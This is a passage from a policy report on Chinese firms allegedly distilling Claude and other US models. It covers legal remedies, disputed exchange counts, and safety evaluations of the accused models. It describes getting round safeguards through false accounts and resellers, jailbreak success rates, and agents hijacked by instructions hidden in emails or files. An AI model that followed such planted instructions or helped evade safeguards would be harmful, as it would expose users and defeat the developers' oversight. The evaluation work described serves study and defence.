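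Anthropic's terms also limit what it could recover from a customer that trained a model on Claude's answers. They exclude damages for lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees of the previous twelve months. If a company paid Anthropic $400,000 in a year for Claude's answers and earned $50 million from a model it trained on them, Anthropic could recover at most $400,000 on a plain contract claim. California does not let a contract limit liability for fraud, so a company that lied to open its accounts might lose the cap's protection. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement protected it better in such cases, because it allowed claims for lost profits when a customer broke the use restrictions and lifted the cap for wilful misconduct.

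Both companies can also ask a court for an injunction. An American court order would be difficult to enforce against a company in China. An arbitration award might be easier to enforce, since China has joined the treaty under which countries recognise each other's awards. Either would do little to stop the spread of a model whose weights the Chinese company had already published.

### Copyright, trade secrets and computer access

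A copyright claim would not depend on who agreed to the terms, since copyright binds everyone. But American law protects only works with a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result. Most of a model's answers therefore have no copyright to infringe. Any right that did exist would usually belong to the customer. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer obeys the terms, which might help it against a customer who broke them, but only if it had rights in the answers to begin with.

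The result can be different when people wrote the training material. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. Ross appealed. Westlaw's editors had written the summaries, so their employer had a copyright to sue on. An AI developer has no such copyright in text its model wrote.

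This makes "IP theft" a legally awkward phrase for American officials to have used about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that evidence of distillation was missing. Even with good evidence, the officials would have to identify the intellectual property they say was stolen.

Trade-secret law is more likely to protect some of what a distiller takes. It covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers sold to any paying customer aren't secret, but a hidden reasoning trace may be, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek's staff of getting around the guardrails that hide such traces. The federal statute allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by examining it. A developer would answer that its customers had promised not to do that and had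 used false names. It could also cite a 2020 appeals court decision, which held that using a bot to take a large part of an insurance-quote database might be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote on the website. Obtaining a few thousand hidden traces through deception is more like that case than collecting a million ordinary answers is.

OpenEvidence, an American company with a chatbot for doctors, tried this theory in February 2025 when it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical credentials to get access and then written prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. The suit did not concern a model trained on the chatbot's answers, so it tests only part of the argument.

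The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who gets into its computers without authorisation. A paying customer has authorisation, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person who may use part of a system does not break the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. Distillation by itself therefore cannot be treated as hacking. This changes once the developer bans the customer. In 2016 the federal appeals court for California held that Power Ventures, a company that collected data from Facebook, acted without authorisation when it continued after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A distiller that opens new accounts under false names after losing the old ones is in much the same position. The developer would have to link the new accounts to the old ones, and damages under the act mainly cover the cost of responding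 to the intrusion, not the value of the copied model.

The law gives a developer the most recourse against a customer that lied about its identity, returned after a ban or tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and much less against one that simply bought answers and trained on them.

### American companies do it too

The clearest admission comes from xAI, which now bans the practice itself. *Elon Musk Testifies xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Model Outputs*, a digest by the blogger spbavarva, reports that Musk confirmed in testimony that xAI had used output from OpenAI's models to train Grok. A transcript would be better evidence, but a company head's admission about his own company deserves more weight than a competitor's accusation. The admission doesn't establish how much the output contributed to Grok. Grok clearly competes with ChatGPT, but whether xAI broke OpenAI's terms depends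 on whether it collected the answers through its own accounts or found them in someone else's dataset.

American companies also copy Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reportedly used output from Moonshot's Kimi for some of its early training data. If so, it probably broke no rule, because Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K2 models under a lightly modified MIT licence that does not restrict their output. In July 2026 the Chinese government accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). This is a fair answer to the claim that only Chinese companies distil, but it does not excuse a company that used false accounts, because the Americans who train on open Chinese models have permission.

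### The charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors trained their models on books, journalism and web pages, mostly without asking the people who wrote them. When those people sue, the developers argue that training is fair use, the exception in American copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in defending that practice and then trying to stop others from doing the same. This criticism is consistent with Lemley's earlier work with Casey, *Fair Learning* (2021), which argued that machine-learning systems should generally be free to train on a database whether or not its contents are copyrighted.

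Critics can also point to the contracts. SpaceXSI's terms give it a permanent licence to what consumers type into Grok and allow it to train on the conversations of people who use Grok without logging in, but they forbid business customers to train anything on Grok's responses.

Developers can reply that their customers agreed to the ban. A company that signs up for Claude, for example, accepts a rule against building a competitor, whereas Anthropic made no agreement with novelists. This reply is stronger legally than morally, because nobody asked the novelists to agree, and crawlers ignored many websites' terms against automated copying.

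A better reply is that a chatbot trained on Claude's answers is meant to substitute for Claude, while one trained on a million novels doesn't substitute for any one of them. Courts deciding on fair use consider whether the copy replaces the original in the market. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Ross lost partly because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. But many illustrators and journalists say generative AI is replacing them too, so this distinction helps the developers less as their models become more capable.

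Substitution does seem to be a real difference between the two kinds of copying. It supports a complaint about unfair competition, but not the idea that OpenAI owns what ChatGPT writes.

### What the clauses leave out

The bans apply to students that compete with their teacher, or in SpaceXSI's case to any student, regardless of whether the student is safe. Suppose two companies train models on ChatGPT's answers. One builds a general chatbot with thorough refusal training and puts misuse filters on its service. The other builds a narrow chemistry model that competes with nothing OpenAI sells, removes every refusal from the training data and publishes the weights. Only the first company has broken OpenAI's clause on competing models. OpenAI's usage policies would still forbid the second company from using ChatGPT itself for anything harmful, but they do not require it to put safeguards in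 its own model.

The exceptions to these bans don't always preserve the developer's safeguards. A customer that fine-tunes one of OpenAI's own models remains behind OpenAI's filters, because the model stays on OpenAI's servers, but a customer that trains its own classifier has no duty to add filters. The open licences require even less. xAI makes people who run Grok 2 responsible for "appropriate safety measures", including filters, but this requirement doesn't extend to models trained on Grok 2's output. DeepSeek's first licence for V3 banned military and some other uses, and it extended those bans to models distilled from V3. The MIT licence it chose for R1 has no such restrictions.

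Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* come closest to a safety condition. In the March 2025 version, Google counts a model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma as a "Model Derivative", and anyone who distributes such a model must pass on Google's list of prohibited uses as a binding term. This restricts how people may use the new model, but the company that trains it can comply without teaching it to refuse anything.

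## The campaigns against Claude and other US models in 2026

For years, American developers had forbidden rivals to train on their models' answers but had published little about how often it happened. In 2026 they began to release numbers. Anthropic released the most, in three disclosures that supply most of the figures politicians and journalists quote. Their value as evidence depends on how far outsiders can trust one accuser's counts and on what a count of requests can show.

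### Anthropic's three disclosures

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about one percent to DeepSeek. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

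The second disclosure was a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, which the press reported two weeks later. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. She said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Standard, the exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, so nearly all of that period came after a White House memo of 23 April condemned the practice.

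The third and largest count appeared in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report that also covers hacking, fraud and surveillance. Its figures for five companies total about 190 million exchanges, of which Alibaba accounts for 151 million. Two of the five, the Beijing developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) and the phone maker Xiaomi, had not appeared in the earlier counts. Anthropic also described the conduct of MiniMax and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, without giving counts. According to Anthropic, the companies typically got round its ban on Chinese customers by using resellers and accounts opened under false identities.

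| Company | February disclosure | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

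All of these figures are minimums. They cover such different periods that they don't show which company was collecting fastest, and Anthropic gave no dates for the February counts.

### Google and the US agencies

Google published a much smaller figure. Mahmood cites a report on distillation by Google's threat intelligence group, dated 12 February, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, mentions an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. That is fewer than even DeepSeek's share of Anthropic's first count, but Google was describing a single attack, so the comparison doesn't show that rivals were less interested in Gemini.

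On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai developer StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory also lists which American models each company had used and recommends defences.

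The US intelligence advisory said the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this means the government probably knew of the campaigns, not that it directed them. The advisory made a stronger claim about the effect of distillation, calling it the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. In February, Anthropic had made the weaker claim that the Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

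### What the companies collected

The campaigns mostly collected examples of coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself using tools. According to Anthropic's February disclosure, MiniMax wanted agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot also wanted data analysis, computer vision and examples of a model operating a computer. DeepSeek's much smaller collection included reasoning on many subjects and Claude's scores of answers against a rubric, for use in reinforcement learning.

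By September, rivals were using Claude in more ways. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had made Claude write out its reasoning on software engineering and other long tasks, then used the transcripts to fine-tune three generations of Qwen models. Zhipu had Claude judge other models' outputs, filter training data, and write new tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi replayed its customers' coding sessions through Claude to produce training data.

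According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers, who thought they were using a Chinese model, had submitted live passwords, company documents and, in one case, surveillance footage from Chengdu.

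The agencies' list is broader and vaguer. For DeepSeek it includes legal work, question answering and creative writing, and for Alibaba it includes customer-service dialogue.

None of these accounts mentions a company collecting Claude's refusals, or its answers to dangerous questions, to teach another model to respond the same way. The closest example is DeepSeek asking Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. A developer could use the same method to teach a model to steer away from nerve agents, but DeepSeek didn't ask for that.

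The companies may still have collected some refusals, since Anthropic lists what they were seeking, not everything they obtained. A company that sends only coding problems will see few refusals, but one that forwards its customers' messages sends whatever they ask, and Claude presumably declined some of those requests. It is unknown whether Moonshot kept those replies.

Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu set out specifically to collect examples of hacking exercises solved by American models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried Claude Fable 5, gave up when that model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude and another American developer's top model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Anthropic does not explain how it knows the employees' reasons, and the account makes its newest product look good. If the account is accurate,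 safeguards can limit what a rival copies from a developer's models, but the rival can then switch to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

### The claim that safeguards do not survive

In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning the systems that stop people using Claude for bioweapons or cyberattacks. It did not support this with an experiment, a test of a Chinese model or a sample of the collected data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic warned in the June letter that companies often release such models with weak safeguards. This is a different claim because it concerns what the second developer does before release, and anyone can check it by testing the released models.

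By September Anthropic had dropped its hedge and wrote that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised laboratory distils it. That is certainly true of filters, account checks and bans. Whether refusals transfer depends on what the student model learns, and Anthropic published no measurements of how often a distilled model refuses.

Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". Its explanation is that reasoning is general, so a student model that learns to reason better from coding transcripts can apply that skill elsewhere. This is plausible, because a student that has copied only code may still make better use of the biology it had already learned. If so, blocking questions about pathogens would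 not be enough to stop a copier from gaining capability in biology.

Anthropic reported only the conclusion. It did not disclose the student model, the number of exchanges or the tests, and "can help" could describe a large effect or a barely measurable one. Outside researchers cannot repeat the work or judge whether the student's extra ability came from Claude or would have come from any good reasoning data.

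### Who checked the counts

The judgement that this traffic was distillation came from the companies receiving it. In her April testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was careful to describe the 16 million interactions as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

In February, Anthropic said it based its judgement on matching internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure, and confirmation from unnamed industry partners that had seen the same actors. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. This is much stronger evidence than a shared writing style, but Anthropic holds all of it.

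A developer can identify who sent a request more easily than it can find out how the answer was used, and OpenAI's evidence of what DeepSeek did with the answers was weak. Anthropic may have had better evidence. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor the training runs. If so, Anthropic could have seen the purpose in the requests themselves. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, which may be how Anthropic learned which Qwen models were trained on the transcripts.

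The evidence is weaker on how the traffic was divided between companies. Several of them bought access through the same resellers, and Anthropic found that some accounts serving Alibaba also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It did not explain how it separated each company's requests. The total across all companies may be accurate even if some of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba came from other companies.

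No outside body has published an audit of any of these counts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, calls them "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts" in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to its October 2026 report. SCSP's headline figure of 44.8 million exchanges is the sum of Anthropic's February and June totals and leaves out the much larger September total.

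The three agencies are the most likely to have checked, since they have intelligence sources that Anthropic lacks. But they didn't describe their evidence, and Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hard for the investigation. The agencies accuse StepFun, which Anthropic's three disclosures do not mention, and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the disclosures name. So they probably had sources besides Anthropic, though those could have been other American developers.

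### Two figures for Alibaba

Anthropic's June and September figures for Alibaba differ by a factor of five, and Anthropic has not reconciled them. Part of the difference is that the September count covers 92 days and the June count 45, but the September daily average is also higher, at about 1.6 million exchanges compared with 640,000. The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding the counts would include some exchanges twice.

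The longer period is not enough to explain the rest. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges must have taken place between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, because Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after Anthropic identified the campaign and complained to the Senate.

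Alternatively, Anthropic may have found accounts that it had missed. The September report mentions a second pool of accounts, which Alibaba turned to when Anthropic banned the first. The account numbers also differ. The June letter gives almost 25,000, while the later report gives nearly 5,000 for the first pool and no figure for the second. Both explanations are probably partly right. These counts measure detected traffic, so a rise in them can come from better detection as well as from more copying.

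### Models from the future

The advisory matches each Chinese company with a list of American models, which makes it look more precise than Anthropic's disclosures, but the list for DeepSeek cannot be correct as written.

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then, but most of the others came out later. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, and the listed Gemini 2.5 previews date from that spring. xAI released Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so those three were not out even by mid-2025. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never used those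 names for its products, and they may refer to two small GPT-4.1 models released in April 2025.

More generously, GPT-5's answers could have gone into a later version, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept the V3 name for versions released as late as December 2025. The agencies would then have the wrong end date, and the list still couldn't describe the R1 that made DeepSeek famous, which is the one they describe as "released in early 2025". Perhaps somebody listed every American model DeepSeek had queried over a year or more and attached the list to the company's two best-known products.

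The list also lacks o1, the model whose hidden reasoning OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting, so the advisory does not confirm the central claim in OpenAI's account of R1.

The agencies make similar mistakes elsewhere. They name Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but Google released it in November 2025, about three weeks after M2. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights under a licence that lets people train on its output, so distilling it did not involve taking anything restricted. The agencies also say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Lambert doubts because of the timing.

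None of this clears DeepSeek or the others, because intelligence agencies can have good evidence and still summarize it carelessly. But outsiders can't see the evidence, so they have to judge how careful the rest of the advisory is mainly by the accuracy of the details they can check. The advisory reasonably supports the claim that DeepSeek queried many American models, but it is weak evidence for any claim about what R1 was trained on.

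### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange can be a one-line answer or a thousand lines of code, so comparing these counts with the size of a training set requires converting them to tokens. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure come to about 32 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 come to about 0.3 billion.

For comparison, R1's fine-tuning set was estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used 20 billion. On these figures, MiniMax had collected enough for a set the size of Olmo 3's, with about 26 billion tokens, while DeepSeek had collected less than a twentieth of what it used for R1.

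Lambert made the same kind of calculation in Interconnects on the day of Anthropic's announcement, but he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, which he called a "substantial amount" that could meaningfully improve a model's later training. DeepSeek would have had under 4 billion tokens, even at 25,000 per exchange. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next model and was probably the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about.

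That verdict was fair in February, but it doesn't apply to the figures in the September report. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July were eighty times its earlier total and amount to 24 billion tokens at the lower rate. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges amount to about 300 billion tokens at the same rate.

The conversion probably overstates how much usable text the companies got. A coding agent usually resends the conversation so far at every step, so much of the traffic is repeated text. Other exchanges produced no teacher text worth training on. For example, most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. However, none of the counts include the transcripts that SenseTime bought from data vendors, which would add to the total.

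### How much of the progress comes from copying

According to the agencies, the "sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication indicate" that distillation is the core of these companies' work. That effort shows that the companies think the material is worth collecting, but they may be wrong, and even if it is useful, distillation may not be the core of their work.

Anthropic's more relevant argument is that its own experiments produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. This is evidence about the effect of distillation, but it is unpublished, like the rest of Anthropic's distillation research. The size of the effect would depend heavily on the student model, because a weak model can gain more from a strong teacher's transcripts than one that is already close to the teacher. Anthropic does not say which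 kind it used.

Lambert is the best-informed sceptic, although as a builder of open models he has reason to dislike restrictions on them. He told his readers in February that the volume of data was a crude measure, because researchers often find that a particular teacher's outputs make their student worse, and getting any benefit is a research problem in itself. In August, writing as natolambert, he said he expects copying to help a lot when a subject is new to the copier, such as the research-level physics in a benchmark called CritPt, on which American models were far ahead. He argues that a first set of a frontier model's answers gets the student started, but that a "long, strenuous process" of filtering and reinforcement learning must follow.

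But in the September report, Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude write practice tasks and the tests that grade them, and that Alibaba used it to build environments for reinforcement learning. The student model still generates every attempt itself, but Claude has helped supply the tasks and environments it trains on. Lambert himself says that good prompts, particularly ones with carefully designed environments, are often the hardest part to get. So the growth of reinforcement learning may change what rivals take from American models without reducing how much it helps them. Some of this is hardly distillation, since a company that uses Claude as a programmer gets the same help whether it is building an AI model or a payroll system.

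The timing of Chinese progress does not fit the agencies' account very well. SCSP plots the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. By its approximate readings, the American lead shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts it at 5. Chinese developers therefore did most of their catching up before or just as the campaigns in the advisory began, and fell back during a year when, according to the agencies, they were copying heavily. Undetected earlier copying could explain this, as could ordinary engineering. SCSP, which is critical of the Chinese companies, writes that "convergence does not establish causation" and accepts that they made some of the gains themselves.

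Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents to see what Chinese organisations had written about distillation, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* in November 2026. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

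These public papers are the only evidence of copying here that doesn't come from an accuser. They show that training on American models' answers was ordinary enough in China for researchers to publish it under their own names. They are not enough to confirm Anthropic's counts, and 10,750 examples is very few compared with 151 million exchanges.

In the same article, a US official said Washington believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in its answer. A former Alibaba engineer explained the appeal of distillation by saying that a developer short of computing power can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard problem,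 then reuse it in training as often as it likes. Lambert similarly calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power. On this view, American models' answers partly replace the chips that export controls keep out of China, and would be valuable even to a company with excellent engineers.

Chinese replies have mainly concerned motive and whether distillation is legitimate. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. After the Alibaba letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Tian described distillation as a common technique and the accusation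 as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He is right that the technique is common, but Anthropic had complained about false accounts and a competitor's purpose, and his answer doesn't address either. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that some are unsure which of the two they are doing.

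On the evidence so far, copying probably gave several of these companies a real advantage in coding and agentic work, but nobody has shown that it was the main source of their progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Alibaba is one of those large companies and, by Anthropic's count, the heaviest user of Claude. If a crackdown stopped that traffic and Alibaba's models kept improving at the same rate, the agencies' "critical core" claim would be hard to defend.

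## Tests of the accused companies' models

Outsiders can't inspect the accused companies' training data, but they can test the models those companies release. If copying strips out safeguards, those models should help with dangerous requests more readily than the American models they allegedly copied. Most tests find that they do, although one Chinese model did well on several. A model can also score badly for reasons unrelated to copying.

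The most systematic tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department. CAISI has an interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the first of these evaluations as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI describes its methods in some detail, and in 2026 it published several findings that favoured a Chinese company.

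### Early tests of R1

In January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal activity. They applied an automated jailbreak to the requests, and R1 failed to block any of them.

Cisco also ran the test on other models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of the model that DeepSeek allegedly copied, complied with 26% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36%. But GPT-4o complied with 86%, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 96%. Llama refused two of the 50 requests, which is too few to distinguish it from R1. Meta is not accused of distilling Llama from a competitor's model, so a model can evidently fail this test without copying.

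In another early test, R1 was 4.5 times more likely than o1 to produce working hacking tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content*. Copying o1's reasoning without its refusals could explain this result, but rushed safety training could explain it equally well.

In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its own service improved it. Judging by Cisco's figure for GPT-4o, matching that model gave little protection against jailbreaks.

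### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

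TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports ranges from the same evaluation of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones, on requests such as phishing and malware. These figures probably come from a different set of jailbreaks, but they also show that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a model reads while working for a user. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents were hijacked. Resistance to hijacking protects users from attackers, so it is a different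 kind of safeguard from refusal training, which protects other people from misuse of the model by its users.

One of the American models in the jailbreak test, gpt-oss, also has published weights, which makes it a closer comparison for DeepSeek's R1-0528. CAISI's summary does not give its score separately. But if the 8% is a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three never complied. If TechRepublic's range includes gpt-oss, it complied with 12% or less. An open-weight model can therefore probably resist a common jailbreak much better than R1-0528 did, so open release alone does not explain DeepSeek's score.

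DeepSeek's priorities may explain more of it, since a company that answers to Chinese regulators has a stronger reason to work on political censorship than on refusing malicious requests. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it described DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Censorship here means agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, which R1-0528 did about 26% of the time when the question was in Chinese. Some of that may come from the Chinese text that DeepSeek trained on. The same model complied with almost any malicious request after a common jailbreak.

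CAISI did not test the safeguards of Kimi K2 Thinking or of the next model it evaluated, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for which it measured only capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). The research group FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that its attacks defeated V4 Pro's safeguards between 98% and 100% of the time. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not prevent this.

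### GLM-5.2

Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest public test of an accused company's safeguards. CAISI compared the model with GPT-5.5, recent versions of Claude Opus, and other Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

| What CAISI tested | How | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
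| Malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests with a clearly malicious purpose, asked plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most requests both ways |
| Building exploits | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Asked plainly and with a public jailbreak | Answered more than the American models, fewer than the other Chinese models |
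| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 attacks, delivered by email, calendar event or document | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to each model | Automated search for an attack, repeated five times | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, fewer than closed American ones |

These results are far better than DeepSeek's in 2025, but depending on the choice of test, GLM-5.2 could appear either fairly safe or entirely without safeguards. It declined most of the 30 malicious requests, which stated a criminal purpose, but carried out every exploit task, none of which stated one. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, so a developer that trained its model to refuse all such work would lose them as customers.

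CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model can comply with a request and still give a useless reply. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The 2025 headline figures for DeepSeek measure only whether a model responded, so they may overstate how much practical help an attacker would have got. The biology test has a similar weakness, because CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct.

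Zhipu's better results are as hard to trace to a cause as DeepSeek's bad ones. Zhipu may have done more safety training than DeepSeek, and its models may also have picked up some caution from American models. Nobody has accused Zhipu of collecting refusals on purpose, but if Claude ignores a planted instruction during a long task, a model trained on the transcript might learn to resist such hijacking too. Copying could then make a model safer in this respect.

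### With and without filters

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public uses them, with the developers' filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as anyone could. This is a sensible way to compare how much the models would help an attacker, but a poor test of whether a student has lost its teacher's refusals, because Opus 4.8 may decline a request itself or Anthropic's filter may stop it.

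Another part of the GLM-5.2 assessment has enough information to separate the two for exploit building. CAISI measured capability on ExploitBench, the benchmark from which it took the ten exploit tasks, using versions of the American models with the filters off and the refusal training still in place. GPT-5.5 scored 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

So refusal training did not stop the American models from building exploits either. Without its filters, Opus 4.8 builds them better than GLM-5.2 does. Any protection the American models' public versions offer against this use must come mostly from filters, which a rival could never have copied. The fact that GLM-5.2 builds exploits therefore doesn't show that any refusals were lost in distillation.

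The gap on biology questions could have the same cause, since CAISI kept the American developers' specialised classifiers on for that test too. CAISI had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters. Testing those versions on the biology questions could show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves, but CAISI has not published such a comparison.

The joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar limit. It shows that the model will help with an attack, but not that its refusals are weaker than those of the American models in the comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI gave Kimi K3 exploit tasks and a simulated attack on a company's network, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection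 of tests, which included no set of plainly malicious requests. They also ran the closed American models with their filters off.

### GLM-5.3 and its accuser

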